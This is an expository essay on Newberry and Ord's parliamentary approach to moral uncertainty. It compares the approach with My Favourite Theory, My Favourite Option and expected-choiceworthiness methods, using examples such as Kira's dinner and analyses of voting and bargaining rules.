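# Newberry and Ord's 2021 report "The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty"

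## The problem the report addresses and the methods it set out to improve on

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which basic moral theory is correct, as opposed to uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain today. Someone may know all there is to know about farms and pigs and still be unsure whether it is wrong to eat meat. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the example of Alice, who has £20 and can spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the nets would do, but she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers.

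*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) is a sixteen-page technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. It proposes a way for people like Alice to decide what to do. Alice imagines a parliament in which each moral theory she finds plausible has delegates in proportion to how plausible she finds it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and she does what they decide.

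The exact question, taken from MacAskill and colleagues' book, is how a person's options rank in appropriateness given her credences, or degrees of confidence, in various moral theories. One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same beliefs and options would prefer it. The term "appropriate" is needed because "right" and "wrong" are already used for the verdicts of individual theories. Alice might choose appropriately and still do wrong according to the true theory.

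Catholic theologians debated a version of this question in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Philosophers then largely neglected it until the end of the twentieth, and some think it isn't worth pursuing. Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that a person's moral credences usually have no bearing on what she should do. If they did, someone who was certain of a false and vicious moral view ought, given her state of mind, to act on it, and nobody is to blame for acting as she ought in that sense. But Harman thinks such people plainly are to blame.

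Harman's example is Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Lately he has been listening to a speaker who holds that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, and he now has 10% credence in that view. If the wrong is grave enough on that view, caution would lead Bob to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach his daughter, and that she could fairly resent him if he didn't. Harman's argument depends on the premise that sincere moral error is no excuse, which she defends but doesn't claim to establish. Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that the relevant credences are the ones a person ought to have given their evidence, not the ones they actually have. Bob's 10% then counts only if the speeches gave him good reason for it. Newberry and Ord note Harman's challenge but leave open what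 sort of "ought" appropriateness is.

### Kira's Dinner

In their deliberately small running example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, listed from best to worst for her own welfare. She divides her credence among four moral views. Three are forms of utilitarianism, on which the only permissible option is the one that produces the most welfare, but they differ over whose welfare counts. On Human Welfare, only humans count. On Vertebrate Welfare, pigs count too, but the welfare of clams is negligible. On Animal Welfare, all animals count, including clams. The fourth view, No Pork, is deontological, meaning that it consists of duties and prohibitions, and it holds that eating pork is always wrong.

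| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that the dish is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible | 30% |

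Philosophers had three main methods on offer before the parliament, and each of them gives Kira a different dinner.

### My Favourite Theory and the counting of theories

Under My Favourite Theory (MFT), an option is appropriate if it is permissible on the theory you have most credence in. Kira's favourite is Human Welfare, so she eats the pork pie. The method is easy to use and doesn't require comparing one theory's values with another's.

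My Favourite Theory (MFT) requires a way of deciding what counts as a single theory. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in ethical egoism, the view that one should pursue only one's own interest. If she divides her 90% equally among ten varieties of utilitarianism, each gets 9%, egoism becomes her favourite theory, and following MFT may lead her to do something she is 90% sure is wrong.

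The same thing can happen with Kira's choice of dinner. Suppose she learns that Human Welfare has two versions, which disagree about a remote question of population size but agree about dinner, and she gives each 20% credence. Vertebrate Welfare, at 30%, now has the highest credence, so her dinner changes from pork pie to linguine, even though what she learned has nothing to do with food.

Gustafsson and Torpman's *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014) responds by treating two theories as one if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. Tracy is unsure exactly how much more, so her 98% is split among 98 versions at 1% each, which count as separate theories because they differ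 in a few rare cases. All 98 agree about the choice in front of her, but under MFT she must still follow utilitarianism, because her credence in it is higher than in any single version of prioritarianism.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that the complaint about Tracy has only two possible sources. It may come from the thought that one should do whatever is most likely to be right, which is a rival method with its own problems. Or it may come from a sense that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a natural way to group theories and MFT can adopt it. The reply is neat, though Gustafsson doesn't say what the natural way is. Even so, it makes Newberry and Ord's judgement that the objections to MFT "appear fatal" look a little too strong.

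In that paper, Gustafsson gives up MFT itself, for a different reason. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories, T1 and T2, and knows that a newly published argument will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but not which one. She will then choose between going "up", which is worth 5 on the theory that gained and 1 on the other, and going "down", which is worth 4 on both. Under MFT, she goes up in either case. If T1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument favours T1, so her plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while going down is worth 4. The sums for T2 are identical. She can therefore see in advance that her plan is worse on both theories, without making any comparison between them.

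One of the 2014 defence's two authors abandoned its position the year after Newberry and Ord's report appeared, because of an argument that isn't in the report.

### My Favourite Option and the stakes

My Favourite Option (MFO) chooses whichever option is most likely to be permissible. For Kira that is the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. MFO avoids the problem of how to count theories, because the probabilities of ten varieties of utilitarianism that agree on the case still add up to 90%. Gustafsson's two-stage case defeats MFO as well as MFT, but Newberry and Ord object to how MFO handles stakes.

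The linguine is impermissible on Human Welfare because Kira would have liked the pie slightly more, and on Animal Welfare because a plateful of creatures that matter morally died for it. MFO treats both verdicts simply as "impermissible" and weighs them only by credence, ignoring how much more serious the second wrong is. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with Susan, who is evenly divided on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. Neither MFO nor MFT can ever select the third option, even though it looks like the obvious hedge, because Susan is certain that it is wrong.

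Defenders of these methods reply that calling the stakes higher on one theory than on another means comparing amounts of value across theories. If such comparisons make no sense, the objection has no basis. Gustafsson still endorses this reply after abandoning MFT.

### Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness

The third method, Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC), does make these comparisons. Each theory gives each option a choiceworthiness score, which measures how strongly the theory favours it. You multiply each score by your credence in the theory, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Standard decision theory handles uncertainty about facts in the same way, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to treat morality differently, even if moral truths are necessary truths. The thousandth digit of pi is also a matter of necessity, but if you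 don't know it, 10 cents is still a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7.

Newberry and Ord attach no numbers to Kira's case, so MEC gives no verdict, but they think lentil curry would probably win, and they expect Kira's parliament to agree. The pie does lose once the pig's suffering or the prohibition on pork carries serious weight, but the curry's win over the linguine is less secure. With the theories on one scale, let *g* be the extra pleasure Kira would get from linguine over curry, and *c* the harm to the clams. The pleasure counts on all three utilitarian views, which together hold 80% of her credence, while the harm counts only on Animal Welfare, which holds 10%. No Pork can be taken as indifferent between the two dishes. Linguine then beats curry by 0.8*g* − 0.1*c*, so curry wins only if the harm to the clams is more than eight times the extra pleasure. If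 it is only five times, MEC favors the linguine, even though every entry in the table stays the same.

That sum was fairly easy because the three theories that mattered all concern welfare. It is harder to compare the wrongness of eating pork, on a view that absolutely forbids it, with a loss of welfare on a utilitarian view. This is the problem of intertheoretic comparisons, and it arises even between similar theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population. Doing this is wrong on average utilitarianism, while not doing it is wrong on total utilitarianism because total wellbeing would double. Neither theory provides a way to tell which wrong is greater.

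MEC also invites fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence determines the choice because its stakes are enormous. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any animal, including the smallest insect, is as bad as killing a human, even by accident. If that theory has a credence of one in a thousand, a drive that kills a thousand insects is, in expectation, as bad as killing a person. Absolute prohibitions make the problem worse. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie and has 1% credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong. No finite number of lives could outweigh that 1%. And since any real person should have some credence in infinite wrongs that count for and against each option, the totals for all their options are undefined.

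Their main defence is that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty. Nobody should give zero credence to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, and whatever solves that problem will probably solve Doug's. They concede that no wholly satisfactory solution exists. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, likewise traces the fault to the expected value theory that MEC is modelled on. This defence shows that the problem isn't unique to MEC, but it doesn't help Doug. Newberry and Ord would rather avoid fanaticism from the start, even if their decisions are less consistent with each other as a result.

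Rescaling the theories so that each has equal influence would ease both problems. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors favour equalising their variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. For example, three options might score 0, 1 and 2 on one theory and 0, 100 and 200 on another. After rescaling, the second theory's much higher stakes would give it no more influence than the first.

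The difficulty is deciding which options to include when measuring the variance. Suppose Kira includes only the dishes on the menu, and the restaurant adds a fourth that she would never order and that is extremely bad according to Animal Welfare. The scores on that theory are now much more spread out, so rescaling squeezes them together and shrinks the gap between clams and curry, which could change the winner. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that all such menu-by-menu versions can produce cycles, favouring A over B, B over C and C over A in separate choices. The paper therefore favours measuring variance across every choice a person might ever face, weighted by how probable each was for that person at the outset. This is a lot to work out for an everyday choice, and Newberry and Ord object that normalisation either breaks principles of this kind or makes MEC even harder to apply.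 Gustafsson adds that it is odd for the right choice now to depend on probabilities a person held in the past. He concludes that MEC with arbitrary exchange rates between theories, kept fixed throughout, may be the best method available.

### From Bostrom's metaphor to the report

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the parliament in 2006, before the report, and developed it with Ord. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, set out nearly all of the method. Theories send delegates in proportion to their probability, and the delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote. The post includes the two-step vote, in which the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes but, unknown to them, the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom gave the example of a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in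 total utilitarianism, who might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates care most about that. He described the approach as "a kind of metaphor", not literally correct and somewhat underdetermined, and mentioned that he and Ord were working on a paper.

The LessWrong post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* described the idea as "under-specified" and invited readers to formalise it together. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, richard_ngo (2019) found that Bostrom's post was still the most cited source after ten years. One reply pointed to a more formal treatment by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, then under review.

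Newberry and Ord call their approach novel, which is fair to the family of ideas, though the mechanism is recognisably Bostrom's. Their own contribution was to test it against MFT, MFO and MEC on a common example, set out the objections to it, recommend proportional chances voting as the voting rule, and give some guidance on which decisions to bring before the parliament. They also suggested that the older methods are themselves parliaments under other rules. MFT, for example, would be a parliament where the largest party holds all the power.

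Ord also co-wrote the fullest defence of MEC, a book with MacAskill and Bykvist published the year before the report. He and Newberry treat MEC as the main rival to their parliament. The book, however, recommends MEC only for theories whose values can be compared, and uses methods from voting theory where they can't be.

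## Seats, voting rule and final count

Newberry and Ord treat a moral parliament as appearing, already in session, whenever someone faces a choice on which her moral theories may disagree. It has no elections or terms of office. It takes her credences and her options as inputs, as MFT, MFO and MEC do.

### Seats

In the simplest version, each percentage point of credence gives a theory one delegate. Kira's parliament then has 100 members: 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. Newberry and Ord avoid fractional delegates by enlarging the parliament. Someone with 99.5% credence in one theory and 0.5% in another can have 200 delegates, 199 for the first and one for the second. This works for any credences that are ratios of whole numbers. It fails for irrational credences, but this matters little because the voting rule they recommend depends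 only on each option's share of the votes.

Delegates vote as individuals and not as parties, so the parliament avoids MFT's counting problem. If Kira divides Human Welfare into two versions at 20% each, the pork pie keeps its 40 votes. Newberry and Ord note that this holds only if all versions of a theory take the same view of the choice at hand. If they differ even slightly over which option is best, their delegates vote for different options, and the split can change the outcome.

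### The menu of voting rules, and the rivals as parliaments

Newberry and Ord mention three common voting methods. Under plurality voting, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Under instant run-off voting, voters rank the options, the last-placed option drops out, and its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot. Under approval voting, voters can approve any number of options.

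The choice between plurality and approval voting can change the outcome in the dinner example. Assume that Kira's delegates vote honestly and make no deals, and that the No Pork delegates have no preference between linguine and curry. Under plurality voting, if all twenty No Pork delegates vote for the linguine, it wins with 50 votes. If they all vote for the curry, the pork pie, which they think nobody should ever eat, wins with 40 votes against 30 each for the linguine and the curry. Under approval voting, they can vote for both the linguine and the curry, and the linguine wins.

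Newberry and Ord note that impossibility theorems in voting theory show that every voting method has at least one important theoretical flaw, and that there is no consensus on which method works best in practice. They therefore describe the moral parliament as a family of possible solutions.

The older methods also belong to this family. MFT can be seen as rule by the largest party, and its counting problem arises because someone must first sort the delegates into parties. MFO is approval voting in which delegates approve every option their theory permits. Kira's dishes then get 40, 50 and 30 votes, which are her credences that each is permissible.

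MEC is range voting, in which voters give each option a score and the highest total wins. If every delegate scores each dish by its choiceworthiness under their theory, using a common scale, a dish's total is 100 times its expected choiceworthiness, so range voting and MEC rank the dishes identically. Different views about how to compare choiceworthiness between theories correspond to different scoring rules. One rule might require honest scores on a common scale, while another might require all delegates to give their worst option 0 and their best option 1.

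For MFO and MEC, the match holds only if delegates may not make deals or vote strategically. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) explain in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* that strategic voters almost never have a reason to give any score except the highest or the lowest. Range voting then effectively becomes approval voting, and any faction with more than half the votes can make its favourite win by scoring everything else at zero. A strategic Human Welfare delegate who thinks the pie only slightly better than the curry would score them 100 and 0, so the vote would lose the information about stakes that MEC is meant to use.

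Newberry and Ord concede that one could take all this to show that the parliament "adds little of substance" to the debate. That seems right for the three older methods. Delegates who can neither bargain nor vote strategically just illustrate a weighted sum, and MacAskill had already compared moral theories to voters in 2010. The parliament becomes a distinct proposal once delegates can make deals, because they may then agree on an option that would not have won any tally of their original preferences. So most of what the parliament adds comes from the negotiation, and from a voting rule that gives a majority some reason to negotiate. Newberry and Ord leave open whether the framework could accommodate every plausible method. If it could, calling a method parliamentary would not distinguish it from the others.

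### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting. A motion is a decision put to the parliament with a list of options, and each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, the delegates negotiate, and they may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose a new option, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for a single option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If Kira's delegates made no deals and the No Pork delegates all voted for linguine, the pie would have a 40% chance of winning, the linguine 50% and the curry 10%.

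This mechanism was already decades old, under the name "lottery voting", when Karnofsky (2022), in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)*, called it a "completely new governance mechanism" and could find no sign of anyone else discussing it. Amar (1984) proposed it as a thought experiment for electing legislators. Officials would draw one ballot at random in each district, so a candidate with 60% of the vote would have a 60% chance of winning the seat. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, applied it to decisions that a group makes directly.

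Newberry and Ord give two reasons for choosing it, one of which is that it avoids the tyranny of the majority, in which a bloc with over half the votes decides everything. Karnofsky describes someone who is 20% convinced that preventing human extinction is overwhelmingly important and 80% convinced of a more common-sense ethics. Under ordinary parliamentary rules, the 80 common-sense delegates could decide every vote.

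An example from Saunders shows why proportional chances look fair. Three-quarters of a society are "economizers", who always want the cheaper option, and one-quarter are "aesthetes", who will pay more for beauty and a clean environment. The society faces four decisions. Majority rule gives all four to the economizers. Tossing a coin each time gives the aesthetes two on average, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Drawing a ballot at random each time gives them one on average, in proportion to their numbers.

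He recommends lottery voting only where a minority would otherwise lose every time. Where alliances shift from issue to issue, everyone can expect to win fairly often, and majority rule satisfies more people. A moral parliament is closer to the case with a permanent minority, since its seats change only when the person's credences do. But its alliances may shift too, because theories that disagree about what to eat may well agree about keeping promises.

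The other reason is that the rule encourages compromise. Suppose 80 delegates value their favourite option at 10, the minority's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 9. The other 20 value their own favourite at 10, the majority's at 0 and the compromise at 4. The two groups' numbers are on separate scales and don't need to be compared. If everyone votes for their favourite, the 80 can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the 20 can expect 0.2 × 10 = 2. If everyone votes for the compromise, the 80 get 9 and the 20 get 4, so both groups gain. Under plurality voting, the 80 would get 10 for certain and would have no reason to negotiate.

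The lottery doesn't achieve this by itself. Heitzig and colleagues point out that when a random ballot decides, voters have no incentive to choose a compromise, even one that is everybody's second choice. If one of the 80 delegates switches to the compromise alone, a 1% chance moves from an outcome worth 10 to one worth 9, a small loss. Switching benefits a delegate only if it leads others to switch, and a delegate does best if everyone else switches and they don't. Heitzig and colleagues avoid this problem with a ballot that lets voters support a compromise on condition that enough others do. Newberry and Ord rely on the negotiation, though they don't specify whether its deals are binding.

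Newberry and Ord distinguish their rule, proportional chances voting, from "random dictator", in which a lottery picks one voter, who then determines the outcome. They accept that the two are mathematically similar, since one way to run proportional chances voting is to shuffle the ballots and draw one. But the word "dictator" suggests that one voter gets their way entirely, whereas in the parliament the winning ballot may already be a vote for a compromise.

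Zachary Brown, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, didn't see why random dictator should be incompatible with negotiation, and his objection looks correct. Voters who know that a lottery will pick one of them can make the same deals beforehand for the same reasons. The two rules then differ only in name, and bargaining is a separate stage that one could add to either.

Karnofsky also worried that someone who loses the draw could ask to hold the same vote again. Brown suggested that a separate body or a fixed rule could set the timetable, much as Kira's hunger determines when her parliament votes on dinner. The problem doesn't arise in this form for Newberry and Ord, because their parliament never holds the draw.

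### The final count

A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that nearly all the delegates reject. Saunders discusses the political version of this objection, in which a racist party wins the draw. He replies that such a party's policies are wrong because they are unjust, not because few people support them, and that some rights may need protection from any vote. A moral parliament can't easily use this reply, since its delegates disagree about what is unjust.

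Newberry and Ord instead change the count, using the two-step vote from Bostrom's post. The delegates expect a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom proposed this to avoid "the cost of the randomization". Here it is meant to keep the incentive to compromise while preventing an option with few votes from winning by chance. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so one can stipulate that they don't know. Newberry and Ord suggest that similar stipulations could deal with other defects of voting systems, such as the incentive to misrepresent one's preferences.

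Newberry and Ord also say that this arrangement would still resist the tyranny of the majority. Two cases that aren't in their report make this doubtful.

In one example, 51 delegates favour one option and 49 favour the other, no compromise exists, and the parliament votes on each motion separately. All the delegates believe that the minority has a 49% chance of winning. In fact, if the same split recurs on 100 motions, the majority wins all 100, whereas a real lottery would give the minority about 49 wins. The belief in a lottery protects a minority only by making the majority willing to deal, so it gives no protection when no deal is possible.

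A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* noticed that a minority in this position would never get its way and would never know it. Another commenter described a case where option A is vastly worse than option B on one theory, but marginally better on a slightly more probable one. The parliament chooses A, because with two options and no deals the procedure is equivalent to MFO and likewise ignores the stakes. One suggested remedy, which its proposer admitted was "quite ugly", was to add dummy motions that the delegates wrongly believe to be real, so that a minority always has something to trade. Bundling real motions together would be less contrived.

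The second case needs three options. Forty delegates support X, which the other 60 think is terrible. Of those 60, 30 slightly prefer A and 30 slightly prefer B, which is nearly identical to A. They expect a lottery weighted by votes to decide the outcome, so they think X has a 40% chance whether they unite or not. Even a slight preference between A and B is therefore a reason not to unite. The votes split 40, 30 and 30, and X wins because it has the most.

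This outcome is worse than either honest procedure would give. Delegates who knew that the most votes would win could have agreed on A and beaten X by 60 to 40, while a real lottery would have given X only a 40% chance. It also shows why the condition on splitting theories matters. If someone has 60% credence in one theory and divides it into two versions that disagree trivially about A and B, the decision can go to a theory with 40%. MFT has the same counting problem, but here it arises because the two versions vote for different options.

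Instant run-off voting in the final count would fix this case. After a tie-break eliminated A or B, its 30 votes would go to the other, which would win by 60 to 40. But it wouldn't help the 49 delegates in the first case, who lose under any rule that lets a majority decide.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, arrive at the same two-step device through a market in which each theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in the theory. This works well for dividing a charitable donation, but many choices can't be divided. In their trolley case, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George in front of it, which will kill him. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in a theory that forbids it, and you can't split the choice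 between them in those proportions.

Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two ways to extend their approach to such cases. The first gives each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to your credence in their theory. The representatives can make contracts before the draw, but here they have nothing to offer each other, so there is a 10% chance that you kill George. The second keeps the bargaining but drops the draw. If the representatives agree on a definite action, you do it. If they don't, you do whatever had the greatest chance of being selected, and if options tie, each is permissible. Here, that means you leave George alone. They credit this idea to Newberry and Ord.

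One objection is that it is ad hoc to have representatives bargain over a lottery and then ignore it. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a theory of appropriate action is meant to recommend a concrete plan to someone who is morally uncertain. The second extension does this and the first doesn't. This is a fair reason to want a definite answer, but it doesn't explain why the option with the largest share should win, since a run-off would be just as definite. The second extension also has trouble with both cases above, because it would always side with the 51% and would pick X at 40%.

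The three co-authors disagree about randomising. One finds it intuitively plausible in cases like the trolley, another finds it "wildly unattractive", and the paper leaves the choice between the extensions open. The trolley is about the hardest possible case for a lottery, because the credences are very uneven and a man's life depends on a single draw. Saunders thinks lottery voting is most suitable when the stakes are fairly small and no option is terrible, and Heitzig and colleagues have in mind frequent decisions that aren't momentous.

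If someone's credence were split 51 to 49 over what to eat for dinner, actually drawing lots each night for a year would give the smaller side about 179 dinners out of 365, while the plurality count would give it none. A parliament could draw lots for dinner and count votes for trolley problems, but it would then need a rule for telling the two kinds of decision apart, and its delegates might disagree about whether eating meat is a small matter.

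## Negotiation: what the delegates would agree to

Newberry and Ord describe the kinds of deals delegates may make but give no model of bargaining. They predict the result of a negotiation by asking which delegates would strongly object to which options. Putting numbers on a few simple cases shows that this method can give the wrong answer.

### Whether promises bind

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give an example with two theories and three options, where each theory values its best option at 1 and its worst at 0. Option A is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, B is the reverse, and C is worth 0.7 on both. Suppose each theory has 50 delegates, who expect the option to be chosen by a lottery weighted by votes. The table below applies that lottery to the example, and its figures appear in neither paper. Each cell gives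 the expected value for the first theory's delegates, then for the second's.

| | Second group votes for C | Second group votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| First group votes for C | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.35, 0.85 |
| First group votes for A | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If both groups keep a promise to vote for the compromise, C, each gets 0.7. If only one group breaks its promise, it gets 0.85, because its favourite and C each have a 50% chance of winning, and the other group gets 0.35. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each group does better by voting for its favourite whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.5.

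Members of a real parliament might keep their word because they will need each other's votes later. Newberry and Ord's parliament convenes when a decision arises, and its delegates may never vote together again. The simplest remedy is to stipulate that deals are binding, much as Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates don't know the vote will be decided by plurality. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested letting delegates sell their votes, since nobody can switch a vote they no longer own. Without a rule like these, proportional chances voting doesn't provide the incentive to compromise that Newberry and Ord claim it does.

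Binding commitments also make threats credible. Kira's No Pork delegates don't care whether she eats linguine or curry. They could commit to voting for the linguine unless the Animal Welfare delegates support them on some other motion. Whether this is blackmail or ordinary trade depends on how they would have voted otherwise, so a model of the negotiation also has to include what happens if nobody makes a deal. In a comment quoted in the LessWrong post, Bostrom wanted to stipulate that delegates don't blackmail each other, but admitted he had no full specification of this.

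### Ballots that make a compromise safe

Heitzig and Simmons (2020) build the commitment into the ballot in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*. They argue that random ballots discourage compromise, but so do nearly all other existing methods, because a strategic majority ignores good compromises under them.

Their first remedy is the Nash Lottery. Voters rate every option, and the method sets each option's chance of winning to maximise the product of the voters' expected ratings, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. Leaving any voter with an expected rating near zero sharply lowers the product. In the example above, C wins for certain. It gives the two groups a product of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while a coin toss between A and B gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

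The second remedy, Maximal Partial Consensus or MaxParC, uses conditional promises. A rating of 30 means that the voter approves the option if more than 70% of voters approve it. The method works out who approves what, draws one ballot at random, and selects the most widely approved of the options that voter approves.

Heitzig and Simmons's *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* explains why nobody gains by backing out. Suppose all 100 delegates in the example give C a rating of 1. Each then approves C only if all the others do, and C wins for certain. If one delegate withdraws, the other 99 approvals lapse and the votes return to A and B. That delegate then expects 0.5 instead of 0.7.

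Heitzig and Simmons compared the two new methods with eight others in over 2.5 million simulated decisions, using voters who ranged from lazy to strategic. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for the least-preferred option to 100% for the favourite. Plurality voting and three other majoritarian methods averaged about 67%, both new methods 61%, and the random ballot 57%. Most simulated voters typically preferred the majoritarian results.

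Heitzig and Simmons conclude that the welfare lost to fairness and consensus is small compared with the inequality that comes with majority rule. In over three-quarters of cases, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the difference in average utility between range voting and MaxParC. The most likely option had an average chance of 65% under MaxParC and 53% under the Nash Lottery, so both methods still left the outcome partly to chance. If moral theories are anything like these simulated voters, many motions would reach the final count without a consensus, even with binding promises. But the voters' preferences came from random models, so we can't infer from the simulations how often real moral theories share a good compromise.

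### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set voting aside and treat the theories as parties to a bargain. They use a standard result from bargaining theory, the Nash bargaining solution, weighted by credence. It selects the option *a* that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

Here uᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option *a* on theory *i*, and pᵢ is the person's credence in that theory. The disagreement point, d, gives the value of failing to reach a deal on each theory. An option is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory. Lotteries between options also count as options.

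The formula needs no intertheoretic comparisons. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies the product by the same factor for every option, so the winner stays the same. Splitting a theory into identical versions doesn't change the winner either, because their exponents add up to the original credence. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that setting exponents in proportion to the number of delegates is equivalent to giving every delegate equal weight in the bargain, so the formula can model the parliament.

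It is harder to choose the disagreement point. Since the bargaining is only a metaphor, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen without a deal, and they look for whichever point gives satisfactory results. They suggest several:

- The worst score that each theory gives to any available option. A variant ignores options that some alternative beats on one theory without being worse on any other.
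- The "random dictator" point, at which each theory's favourite has a chance of winning equal to the person's credence in the theory. This is roughly what Newberry and Ord's delegates expect if they make no deals. It is undefined if a theory has two equally good favourites, as No Pork does.
- A point fixed from outside, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The choice affects how much credence counts. Suppose a person has 90% credence in one theory and 10% in another, and the possible deals are worth *x* on the first and *y* on the second, where *x*² + *y*² can't exceed 1. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed this case, and the figures below are new calculations. If bargaining starts from zero and credence enters only through the exponents, the resulting deal is worth 0.32 on the 10% theory. If bargaining starts from the random dictator point of (0.9,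 0.1) with equal exponents, the deal is worth 0.29 on that theory. If credence sets both the starting point and the exponents, it is worth only 0.16. Anyone who uses the weighted formula with the random dictator point is counting credence twice, and needs a reason for doing so.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC. One reason was that the result can depend on whether a person considers several choices separately or together. The other involves James, who is unsure whether to give his charitable budget to poverty relief or animal welfare. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money spent on it, and the disagreement point is the worst outcome, then under the Nash solution James should split his budget in proportion to his credences. Many people find that attractive, but the formula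 depends only on expected value according to each theory, so tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole budget scores just as highly. People who want to split their donations generally wouldn't be as happy to toss a coin.

The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is more favourable to bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote its conclusion that bargaining is "not obviously superior" to MEC, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

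### The Moral Marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues base their disagreement point on property rights. In their Moral Marketplace, if there is no deal, each representative spends their own share of the resources as they like. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the two sides equal exponents, so credence affects the outcome only through the initial shares.

Their main example, called Procreation, is about Jane, who is giving away her savings. She is evenly torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility initiative, a contraception initiative or bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of her money that go to each, the choiceworthiness of her donations is

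- 10f − 10c + 3m on total utilitarianism
- −10f + 10c + 3m on anti-natalism

Without a deal, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception, which cancel out and are worth 0 on both theories. If both representatives buy bed nets instead, the result is worth 3 on both. The product of the gains is then 9, the highest possible, so Jane should give everything to the malaria charity.

The contract must also be binding. If the utilitarian representative signs it and then spends her half on fertility, the outcome is worth 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 on her theory and −5 + 1.5 = −3.5 on the other. The anti-natalist representative has the same incentive to break the contract.

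For choices between indivisible options, the representatives hold lottery tickets instead of money. In another of the paper's cases, a flood threatens 10 giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries trapped in another. You can save all the giraffes, all the canaries, or 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. You are evenly divided between a view on which all these lives count equally and one on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe. Without a deal, the lottery between saving all the giraffes and saving all the canaries is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Saving some of each is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives would agree to it. The paper gives 16 and 8, which don't match its numbers of survivors, but both representatives would still agree with those values.

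### Kira's dinner again

Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would choose the lentil curry, since no delegates would strongly object to it. But the curry is the worst of the three dishes for Kira's own welfare, so it is the worst option on Human Welfare. By voting for the pork pie, that theory's 40 delegates can expect a 40% chance of their favourite. A deal that made the curry certain would give them their worst outcome, so they could gain from it only if other delegates gave them votes on other motions in return.

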